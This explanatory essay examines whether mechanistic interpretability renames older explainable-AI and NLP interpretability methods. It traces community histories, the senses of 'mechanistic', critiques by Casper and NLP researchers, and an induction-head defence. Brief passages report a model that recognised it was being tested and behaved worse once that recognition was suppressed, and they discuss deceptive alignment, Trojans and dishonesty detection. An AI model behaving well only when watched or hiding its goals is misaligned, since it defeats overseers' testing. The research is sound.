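# Does mechanistic interpretability reinvent explainable AI under new names?

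## The research communities and the word "mechanistic"

Mechanistic interpretability (MI) is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internal parts of neural networks to explain what the networks do. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers used in the arithmetic. Nobody can tell just by looking at the weights why a network gave one answer rather than another.

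The name "mechanistic interpretability" (MI) dates from 2020, when other researchers had already been trying to explain neural networks for years. Some of them object that MI researchers took over their methods and renamed them. Whether the objection holds depends on what the methods are, who had them first, and what people mean by "mechanistic".

### The basic methods

Suppose a language model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict the next one. The correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". A good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and a researcher wants to know how.

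As the model processes the sentence, each component produces a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. A component can be a single neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. A *probe* is a small classifier that the researcher trains on activations. To look for grammatical number, the researcher collects the activations at the last word of several thousand such phrases, labels each phrase by whether its subject is singular or plural, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new phrases, the activations contain information about grammatical number, but the model may not use it.

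*Ablation* tests whether the model uses a component. The researcher removes or overwrites the component's activation, for instance by setting an attention head's output to zero, and checks whether "are" loses its lead over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". *Activation patching* is a more delicate version. The researcher saves the component's activation from a run on "The key to the cabinet", then substitutes it during a run on the original phrase. If the model now prefers "is", that component was carrying the subject's number. The two phrases differ by one letter, so the swap disturbs little else.

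An *attribution score* is a number for how much one part of the input, or one component, contributed to the output. Here "keys" should get a high score for the prediction "are", and "cabinet" perhaps a negative one. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour. In this example it might consist of a head that picks up the subject's number, another that moves it to the end of the phrase, and some neurons that then raise the probability of "are". (That circuit is invented, but it is the sort of thing circuit researchers report.)

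A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A few dozen of the many thousands of dictionary entries might be active at the word "cabinet". With luck, one of them responds to plural subjects and another to furniture.

### Three communities

Explainable AI (XAI), the largest of the fields that use these methods, develops explanations of model outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) traces the field to demands from companies and researchers for ways to interpret and validate neural networks, especially in law and medicine. Its search of the Web of Science database for "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018 and rapid growth after that.

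XAI has long centred on attribution, which means scoring how much each part of an input mattered. Two of its best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, can do this for practically any model because they only need to feed it altered inputs and record the outputs. For image classifiers, the dominant tool was the saliency map, a heat map over the pixels. Researchers usually computed it from gradients, which measure how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if a pixel changed slightly.

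Images mattered so much because machine learning in those years was largely about them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which gives the fullest history of the communities, cites Saphra's count of papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. More than three times as many of those papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

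Meanwhile, language researchers had built their own field, natural language processing (NLP) interpretability. From about 2016, computational linguists published studies of what language networks learn about grammar, at first mostly on recurrent networks, which preceded today's Transformers. Subject-verb agreement across an intervening noun, as in the cabinet example, was an early test case. The BlackboxNLP workshop, first held in November 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability a track at its main conference.

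These researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods from computer vision, but they mainly studied the geometry of a model's internal representations, mapped where its attention heads attend, used probes, and examined the behaviour of single neurons. Some of the neuron studies were purely correlational and some used interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that MI researchers now use all of these methods.

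The MI community here means the researchers who gathered around the Circuits work and its successors, whatever methods they use. It began in computer vision. In March 2020, a team at OpenAI under Chris Olah began the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) compared the team's approach to early microscopy. It said that most interpretability work looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour, and proposed instead to spend thousands of hours, if necessary, studying individual neurons and the weights between them.

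Their specimen was InceptionV1, an image classifier, and they put forward three claims about networks like it:

- Networks consist of meaningful features, each of which is a direction in the space of a layer's activations and often just one neuron.
- Weights connect the features into circuits, and a patient reader can find algorithms in the weights.
- The same features and circuits form again in different models.

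They called all three claims speculative. They also acknowledged that others had already suggested versions of the claims about features and about recurrence, a point that later became contentious.

Their work was more distinctive in how thoroughly it examined a single case. They gave seven lines of evidence that a family of neurons detects curves. In one, they set a group of weights by hand, following their theory of how the circuit worked, and got curve detectors that behaved much like the originals. They also reported difficulties, such as a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In another case, one layer had a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car feature was spread across neurons that otherwise mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, a name now used for the general hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has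 neurons by using overlapping directions. MI researchers later took up SAEs largely to untangle superposition.

Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language, starting a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, in December 2021. Its best-known early result, from March 2022, was on induction heads. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model can predict "B" because some attention heads search for an earlier "A" and other heads work with them to attend to whatever came after it. NLP researchers had already described individual attention heads that behaved predictably, but this work explained how heads act together, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it excited them too.

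Most people who joined the new community came from outside NLP, and some came from outside machine learning. Many had accepted the argument that language models could threaten human existence and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, became a main route into the community. Until mid-2023, members posted most of their findings on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication altogether, arguing that it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

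As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that the MI community existed, while MI researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline, the first academic conference paper to use the label "mechanistic interpretability" for its own work appeared at ICLR in 2023. Once such papers began to appear, NLP researchers publicly complained that they had seen much of the work before.

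Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for the claim that the two language communities are united by one goal, AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history doesn't quite support this. They tie the safety motive, at least in the sense of catastrophic risk, to the MI side, and say the two sides share curiosity, social responsibility and the wish for better tools.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a version of events from the MI side. He writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable black boxes, and that Olah was among the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for opening them. He adds that his view is inevitably coloured by what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. His claim about Olah depends heavily on the word "systematic", because Olah began his work on circuits in 2018, the same year computational linguists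 held their first workshop on looking inside language models.

### Why Olah chose the word

Olah explained why he coined the term in two social media posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint. Around 2018 he was working at Google Brain, where many of his colleagues deeply distrusted saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted such people to see that he was doing something quite different and to "give it a second look". When he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used "mechanistic" to describe its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

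The colleague had reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe's list of critical papers includes one from 2018 in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency methods give nearly the same picture whether a network's weights are trained or random. Those pictures barely depend on what the network has learned, so they cannot explain much about it.

Olah's posts are recollections from several years later, but a contributions note from the time confirms the date and the meaning he gives. According to the note, which appears at the end of Olah and colleagues' 2020 essay, he began in 2018 to study "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". The only direct evidence for his motive is his own account, though it fits what else we know about the reputation of saliency maps.

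Olah was contrasting his work with XAI for images, not with NLP interpretability, whose researchers were already studying the insides of models. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that his approach was new and important within computer vision, but hold that in language it directly continued an existing field. The MI community kept the word "mechanistic" when it moved to language models. There, the contrast with saliency maps did little to distinguish its work, because existing NLP researchers did not mainly rely on saliency either.

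### Four senses of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use "mechanistic interpretability". Two are about what the research does, and two are about who did it. The table applies each sense to the 2022 paper that introduced the ROME method and to a typical early study in which linguists trained probes on a model's activations without intervening on them.

| Sense | What counts | ROME | Early probing study |
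|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, explaining at least part of the way from input to output | Yes | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including weights and activations | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the MI community | No, by one MI researcher's sorting | No |
| Broad cultural | Any AI interpretability research, above all on language models | Yes | Yes |

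In the narrow technical sense, a causal mechanism is a function that turns some of a system's variables (the causes) into others (the effects). Induction heads qualify, but tests that compare only inputs with outputs don't, because they don't involve the model's internals. Some researchers in causal interpretability want a stricter rule, under which an explanation must cover the complete path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they don't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, or how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B".

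ROME shows how much the technical and cultural senses of "mechanistic" can differ. Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to locate the parts of a GPT model that matter for recalling a fact, then edited the weights to change the fact. This is clearly a causal study of the model's internals. Yet Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), a popular guide to the field, classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited the technique to the ROME paper, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic.

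Saphra and Wiegreffe, who both come from the NLP side, assign papers to communities by the authors' networks and background. They count a paper as MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI or alignment community, and as NLP interpretability if its lead authors have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers. Sorting papers by social ties will naturally show that the label follows those ties. Better evidence that "mechanistic" has a cultural sense comes from Nanda, who belongs to the MI community. His guide describes the field as the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks. But, as Saphra and Wiegreffe note, he gave no strict technical criterion for separating it from the rest of interpretability. He wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste.

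Whether mechanistic interpretability (MI) reinvents earlier work depends largely on which sense of "mechanistic" is used. In the broad technical sense, linguists were doing mechanistic interpretability in 2016, four years before it had the name. The narrow technical sense excludes many of those early studies, but also much of what the MI community publishes.

### How the meaning widened

For several years, explicit definitions stayed close to the original idea. The Anthropic group gave the first in 2021, comparing their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Nanda (2024) made much the same comparison in a July talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*. He also stated the hypothesis behind it, that models learn algorithms humans can understand, but there is no incentive for those algorithms to be legible.

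Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in the same year that MI papers already rarely mentioned causality, and that many researchers applied the label to any inspection of a model's internals. MI researchers had even readopted gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that Olah had coined the term to distance his work from. In 2024, Olah remarked that "mechanistic interpretability" had become an umbrella term.

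In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best-known groups in the field, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the complete reverse engineering of networks as its guiding goal. An appendix sets out the broad usage as a definition. Work is "mechanistic" if it concerns model internals (weights or activations), and it is "interpretability" if it aims to understand or explain a model's behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is any work that meets both conditions, so a probe that helps to explain behaviour counts, whether or not anybody has found a mechanism.

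In a footnote, the team says the definition is deliberately much broader than a focus on mechanisms or reverse engineering, partly because of SAEs. Much of the MI community works on SAEs, but the team thinks they are about representations rather than mechanisms, and that their approximation error is far too large for the work to count as reverse engineering.

The definition still excludes some work that uses model internals. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate was 0%, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The DeepMind team counts this as a use of model internals but not as interpretability, because the purpose was mainly control. The team now considers such work part of its job, along with methods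 that explain behaviour without looking inside the model, such as reading its written reasoning.

The 2026 forum post *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?* warns newcomers reading older texts that "mech interp" used to mean reverse engineering, which people now call "ambitious mech interp", and that the current broad meaning used to go by "transparency techniques". The author thought the change was reasonable. One commenter asked whether people really apply the term to things like linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms, and said it would be "perverse" if they did. Another answered "Yep" and linked to the posters from that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML.

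Not everyone has accepted the looser use of the term. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed reserving it for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about things actually present in the model. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the field by its aim of translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that humans can understand, although their taxonomy includes methods that observe a network without intervening. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives causal explanation of model behaviour as the aim. The July review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the old question of what algorithm a model implements, but it presents the field as an extension of probing, attention maps and saliency maps, a more favourable view of saliency than Olah's initial one.

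The MI community has not settled on any of these proposals. As of April 2026, it did not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

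## The charge: old methods, new names and missing citations

Critics of the MI community often make their complaint all at once: the methods are old, the names are new and the citations are missing. The complaint contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Other researchers were using the methods before the MI community took them up.
2. MI papers did not cite that earlier work.
3. New names hid the overlap from people on both sides.
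4. All this did harm, for instance by costing researchers time on experiments that somebody had already done.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who uses an old method and credits its inventor has done nothing wrong, and a new name does little damage if the paper also gives the old one. Harm is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what MI researchers would have done if they had read more.

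### Casper's "blind spots"

One of the fullest early versions of the charge came from within AI safety. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, published *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, which criticized what he called "the AI safety interpretability community", roughly the MI community. He thanked Olah and Nanda, among others, for discussing the post with him.

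He had often heard people in the community advise junior researchers to dive into projects and not focus much on reading the literature. He had also heard them call other people's work "traditional interpretability", somewhat pejoratively. To show how much they were leaving out, he cited *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey he had written with Räuker and others. Of its 21 subsections, one was on circuits, and only four included a significant share of work from the safety community.

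That count depends on how the survey divided the literature, and it measures the range of topics rather than the amount of work on each. It is decent evidence that safety researchers were working on a small part of interpretability, but it can't show that they had reinvented the rest.

In a heading, Casper accused the mechanistic interpretability community of having "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several paradigms, and he gave a series of examples under it. These are three different accusations, and his examples don't all support the same one.

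In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Casper said that he valued interpretability mainly for finding and fixing bugs in models, and that most of the safety community's effort was going into basic understanding. Someone with his priorities would naturally see the neglect of a literature full of tools as a serious loss.

### Mechanistic hypotheses as programs

Casper's first and most ambitious example is circuit research, which he describes as alternating between proposing a hypothesis about what a network is doing and testing how well it explains the network's internals. He thought the hard part was coming up with the hypothesis. Testing it might not be that difficult, thanks to methods like causal scrubbing, which swaps out activations that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right and checks whether the network's behaviour stays the same.

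A hypothesis of this kind is in effect a program. For "The keys to the cabinet" it might have three lines: find the subject, check whether it is plural, and pick the verb to match. If the researcher works out the program from the task, or from examples of the network's inputs and outputs, this is *program synthesis* or *program induction*, which computer scientists have long studied and written textbooks about. If the researcher works from the network's structure instead, this is much like translating between programming languages, with the weights as the source code.

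Casper then argued that all of these are hard. Synthesis and induction had failed to scale to large problems. Even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic and relied on many hand-written rules, and language models had had limited success with it. That last premise is now outdated, since language models have become far better at translating code. Casper expected networks to be even harder to translate because their weights, unlike Python and Java code, are not made of discrete symbols that people can read.

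In his view, MI researchers had avoided the difficulty by explaining only simple processes that a person could program by hand. He borrowed an argument from Cynthia Rudin, a well-known critic of black-box models, that nobody should use deep learning on a problem if a human can easily write a program to solve it. The approach therefore fails for the networks that most need explaining. Solving toy problems by hand should help with those networks no more than writing toy programs by hand helps with program synthesis.

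He concluded that MI could be very useful in practice only if it automated the production of hypotheses, and that other fields had already started doing this. Researchers had extracted decision trees from networks, distilled networks into programs in small specialised languages, and translated architectures into symbolic graphs. Some of them seemed to be making faster progress than the safety community towards that community's own goals. But he admitted that this work had not scaled or proved very useful for many practical problems either.

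One commenter thought the link to program synthesis "possible but far from obvious". The commenter wrote that MI researchers should perhaps pay more attention to those fields, but that "reinventing", "reframing" and "renaming" were "far too strong". The commenter also objected that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that helped with real ones.

Casper replied that such payoffs were completely plausible but the argument was a little hand-wavy. He thought the link to program synthesis suggested that toy problems in MI were fundamentally more tractable than real ones. He also said toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, but he saw no clear trend towards that after six years of circuits research.

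The commenter was right about verbs such as "reinvented". Casper gave good reasons to think that MI has run into an old problem, but not that MI researchers rebuilt an old solution and gave it a new name. He wrote that he knew of nobody in the community who had pointed out the connection before. His argument is about unread literature and wasted effort, and in his reply he defended that argument but not the word "reinvented".

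MI researchers were at least partly aware of the resemblance. Another reader reminded Casper, who comments as scasper, that Olah and Nanda had both written about the comparison between MI and recovering source code. Casper answered that those posts drew analogies but did not provide methods.

### Casper's other examples

Some of his shorter examples fit the verbs better. He argued that other researchers had long studied, under the name "entanglement", what the MI community calls superposition. He also argued that contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method for detecting dishonest outputs, was a kind of probing, and that the paper introducing it did not address the literature on probes. Both claims concern precedence, citation and naming together, and anyone can check them against the older papers.

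He also warned that some attempts to find circuits were only a form of network compression. If a researcher deletes every part of a network that a task doesn't seem to need, what remains may perform the task without being the mechanism the full network uses. He cited work from 2020 in which Ramanujan and colleagues started with networks that had random weights and had never learned the task. They produced subnetworks that could do it solely by pruning the weights that harmed performance.

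Casper was less critical when he compared deceptive alignment with Trojans. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training while it pursues other goals, and a Trojan is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, typically planted by tampering with the training data. Casper thought that detecting deceptive alignment and detecting Trojans were almost identical technical problems. He didn't count this as a major blind spot because, he said, many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on Trojans. One commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that what counts as deception depends on a model's reasoning and may not show up as wildly different behaviour.

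The comments also include a clear case of a missing citation. A reader asked whether causal scrubbing duplicated work by Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction, a theory for checking whether a simple high-level model faithfully summarises the causes and effects inside a network. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that the team had known this work well and thought their own was importantly different, but seemed to have forgotten to cite it.

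### What the NLP researchers said

NLP researchers made their complaints mostly on social media, in 2023 and 2024, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected them.

| Critic | Objection | Work at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov, 2023 | The paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years or so, including direct precedents and better baselines | The representation engineering paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
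| Jacob Andreas, 2023 | It was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again" | Not identified |
| Yoav Artzi, 2023 | An ability of language models was probably "not new", and recalled an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg | Not identified |
| Shauli Ravfogel, 2023 | The work had been "published in the past" | Not identified |
| Michael Saxon, 2023 | Some people who study large language models don't engage meaningfully with the ACL literature | No single paper |
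| Tim Davidson, 2024 | The MI community was rediscovering "manifolds with non-trivial topologies", meaning curved shapes, such as rings, in the data | The community in general |

The critics did not all make the same claim. Andreas, Ravfogel and Davidson were talking about precedence, Saxon about reading and citation, and Belinkov about both. Artzi wrote in his post that an ability of the models is likely not new, and he granted that current models are probably much better at it. That is a milder claim than the one in Saphra and Wiegreffe's summary, where he calls specific MI work "not new".

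The critics' tone also varies. Davidson found the rediscovery "amazing/exciting" to watch as well as concerning, and recommended another researcher's work so that people could "skip some steps". Belinkov called the paper he criticised important. In another post that year, he invited MI researchers to submit to BlackboxNLP and the main NLP conferences, and said shared venues would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods.

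Belinkov's complaint is the easiest to follow up, because he named the authors. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's activations that go with a concept such as honesty. They can use these patterns to read what the model is representing, or to change its behaviour by altering the activations as it runs.

At least one post on the safety community's own forums makes a similar criticism of the reading half. *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* points out that training a linear classifier on activations (a probe) is "extremely well known", and that an ordinary probe seemed to do just as well in the paper's own comparison. The post's author was unsure exactly what that comparison covered and noted that one experiment is not much evidence.

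According to *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues presented their approach as an alternative to the circuit-level analysis popular in MI, which they thought might not scale to large systems. So the only complaint in the collection that can be tied to a particular paper is about safety researchers who argued against mainstream MI. It supports a charge against AI safety research in general better than it supports a charge against the Circuits tradition.

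The six posts show that experts were annoyed, and roughly why, but not how common the problem was, because people rarely post about papers that cite everything they should. Saphra and Wiegreffe go further, arguing that MI researchers often reinvent the methods and rediscover the findings of NLP interpretability, and are also repeating its debates. NLP researchers had already argued over whether correlations are enough or an explanation needs causal evidence, whether to look for simple features or complex subnetworks, and how powerful a probe can be before its success reflects the probe more than the model.

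They also describe how the gap gets passed on. Popular MI tutorials and guides often begin their account of the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who relies on them can miss what computational linguists published from 2016 to 2020. One example of the gap is that Nanda credits activation patching to the ROME paper, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks two years earlier.

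Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting confusion over terminology a historical accident and don't accuse anyone of bad faith. Others have repeated the story more bluntly. The personal blog post *Why mechanistic?* (ashhass, 2025) says that the interpretability of language models was "rebranded" as mechanistic, and refers readers to Saphra and Wiegreffe. Repetitions like this show that the charge has spread but add no new evidence for it.

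### The charge from explainable AI

The XAI version of the charge is harsher because it concerns motives as well as conduct. It appears in a comment on a June 2025 post by the MI researcher Lee Sharkey.

Sharkey (2025) argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that MI inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. This contradicts the common view that MI is too young to have an agreed set of concepts and methods. For example, finding the inputs that most excite a neuron is basically what Hubel and Wiesel did with animals in 1959, and ablation is the counterpart of experiments that burn or cool parts of a brain.

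He even described a rediscovery, in which MI researchers were puzzled to find single neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists had been observing this since perhaps 1998 under the name "mixed selectivity". *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) similarly describes SAEs as a "resurgence" of sparse dictionary learning, with citations going back to 1996.

Sharkey readily conceded that the methods were old, but a commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* complained that he had left XAI out of their history. The commenter found it questionable that Olah coined the label "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his research from explanation methods with fundamental weaknesses, when MI methods then "repeatedly fall prey to the exact same points of failure". The commenter was not surprised that sparse dictionaries failed, but thought the failure should have provoked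 more discussion of how the community does science, given how long it took anyone to call attention to it. The commenter also argued that XAI and causal discovery already had a wide literature on these problems, which MI researchers mostly ignored.

The commenter's explanation of why Olah chose the word matches Olah's own. But a new name isn't suspect if the method avoids the old problems, so the accusation depends on whether MI methods fail in the same way as the older ones.

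Later research gives the charge considerable support. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some were bound to come out positive by chance. The equivalent test for an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still produces an explanation.

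Some saliency maps failed this test in 2018, and the paper cites studies in which probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction have since failed versions of it. In the paper's own small demonstration, a probe on a randomly initialised language model predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with better than trivial accuracy.

"The exact same points of failure" is still an overstatement. The paper traces the trouble with attribution, probes and SAEs mainly to underspecification, where many different explanations fit the data equally well and the method can't identify the right one. Ablation and circuit discovery suffer mainly from overdetermination, where a network often has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Removing one may then change nothing, and several incompatible circuits may all pass the tests. Both problems leave researchers with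 competing explanations, but they need different remedies.

The commenter's point about reading is better supported. The obvious safeguard is to compare each result with what the same method finds in a random network, and according to the paper, researchers working on probes were already moving towards this comparison in 2018 and 2019.

Prominent XAI researchers have recently been less accusatory, treating MI as part of their own field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka compare it with "other strands of XAI". *Position* (2026), an ICML conference paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, lists MI among XAI methods and classes SAEs as concept-based explanation methods, which describe a model in terms of human concepts.

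They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 31% were about concept-based explanation, including SAEs, 19% about mechanistic interpretability, and 18% about feature attribution. The categories overlap, and the researchers suspect that many SAE papers are presented as mechanistic. The model agreed with the researchers on 88% of the 25 answers they spot-checked.

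Their complaint is about foundations rather than credit. Of the papers they surveyed, 77% proposed new methods, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Srinivas (2026) makes the same criticism of both attribution and SAEs in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. He argues that after thousands of papers, researchers have not agreed on a definition or a standard way to evaluate either. He uses "XAI" for both explainable AI and interpretability, and remarks that calling a paper an interpretability paper is enough to make it one.

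If they are right, MI researchers did not escape the problems of XAI by adopting a new name. But Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods meant to be useful to people such as developers and decision-makers. They exempt research on model internals that mainly aims to understand deep learning scientifically, and many MI researchers would describe their own work that way.

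## The reply that mechanistic work has different goals and asks for stronger evidence

Defenders of MI can concede that most of its tools are old. They reply that MI researchers use those tools to recover the algorithm a network runs, which nobody can do with a saliency map, and that claiming to have found an algorithm requires stronger evidence than reporting a saliency score.

### Recovering the algorithm

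*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defined mechanistic interpretability as "attempting to reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by transformers" and compared this goal to recovering a program's source code.

Source code determines what a program will do with any input, including untested ones, while a saliency map describes a model's response to one input at a time. For "The keys to the cabinet", a model that memorised which verb tends to follow "The keys" could produce the same map as a model that finds the subject and checks whether it is plural. The two models might behave differently with a rare noun, but a researcher couldn't tell from the map which model produced it.

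Elhage and colleagues began with toy models. These had at most two layers and contained only attention heads, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with blocks of neurons. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, a head adds this to the vector at position $i$:

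$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices. Two other weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, set $A_{ij}$ by comparing the vectors at the two positions. So $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ separately determine what information it takes.

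In a one-layer model, the researchers could multiply these matrices out into tables and read the model's behaviour directly from the weights. Much of that behaviour consisted of simple patterns, such as raising the probability of "mind" when "keep" had appeared earlier and the current token was "in".

The tables also exposed mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and that attending to "keep" makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely as the next word. The head then helps with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But attending to "keep" has the same effect from either word, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found that such errors were very common, though they didn't measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions.

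Reading a model's mistakes off its weights is a good example of what reverse engineering can offer, but it is less clear that the result counts as understanding. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one of these tables has around 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding of the model to knowing what it means to query a large database, because the algorithm was no longer a mystery but there was far too much detail for anyone to hold in their head.

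### Induction heads

The two-layer models contained induction heads, which are still the defenders' best example. Take a text with the pattern A B … A, where A is "Mrs" and B is "Dursley", and treat each as a single token. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", two heads in different layers combine to predict "Dursley":

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* looks one place back from every position and writes down what it finds there. The vector at "Dursley" now includes a record that "Mrs" came just before.
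2. In the second layer, at the second "Mrs", the *induction head* searches the earlier positions for one whose record reads "Mrs". This leads it to "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The induction head searches by what came before each token rather than by the token itself. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls the search *prefix matching* and the last step *copying*. A one-layer model can't do this search because a head can't use the output of another head in the same layer.

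Elhage and colleagues tested the theory on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary English statistics are no help. The induction heads still attended to the tokens the theory predicted. The researchers also checked the weights for evidence that one combination of matrices matches identical tokens and another copies them, as the theory says they should. Matrices that do either tend to have positive eigenvalues. By this measure, all the induction heads scored extremely high on both matching and copying, although the researchers weren't sure that eigenvalues were the best summary of either.

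Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran a tougher test in a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). His team replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions written from the theory, and compared the results with ablating the heads altogether. A perfect previous-token head recovered 99% of the performance lost to ablation. An idealised induction head recovered about 65%, and another 10% once the team let it match two tokens in a row. This left about a quarter of the real induction head's effect unexplained, which a picture of its attention would not have shown.

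The original account also had to be corrected because a software bug had distorted one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still held, but the model was more complicated than it had seemed.

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they use what they have already read, which is called *in-context learning*. Olsson and colleagues then made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They studied 34 models and carried out more than 50,000 ablations.

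"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports an experiment that altered the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that attention searches over, automatically included some information from the previous position. A previous-token head normally supplies that information. With this change, induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the sudden improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. The paper rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

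### What a probe or a saliency map would miss

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the activations at "Dursley" to predict the preceding token. The probe should succeed, because the previous-token head has put that information there. The researcher would learn that the model stores the preceding token, but not which head put it there or that another head uses it to find where to attend.

A gradient-based saliency map might well highlight the earlier "Dursley", which the induction head copies, but miss the earlier "Mrs", which the head needed to find it. Elhage and colleagues explain that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in that position's record hardly alters the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. They offered this as an example for thinking about attribution methods and did not report an experiment on it.

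Attribution methods that alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP, should do better and give the earlier "Mrs" a high score, because removing it would break the pattern. But even perfect scores would not show which algorithm the model uses. Elhage and colleagues point out that some models could build induction heads in a second way, by finding the earlier "Mrs" and using arithmetic on its position to look one place further along. Both algorithms depend on the same two tokens, so they could produce the same scores, and a researcher has to look inside the model to tell them apart.

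The defenders' case is strongest here because they can name a fact about the model, describe an experiment that would establish it, and explain why an input score can't.

### What linguists already knew about attention heads

Computational linguists already knew something about how attention heads behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that by 2019, Clark, Htut and their colleagues had found correlations between grammatical structure and attention in BERT-type models, and Voita and colleagues had found a causal relationship. Kovaleva and colleagues had described individual heads with predictable patterns. Previous-token heads, which make up one half of the induction circuit, were also familiar. Olsson and colleagues remark that the existence of these heads across many language models "seems widely accepted".

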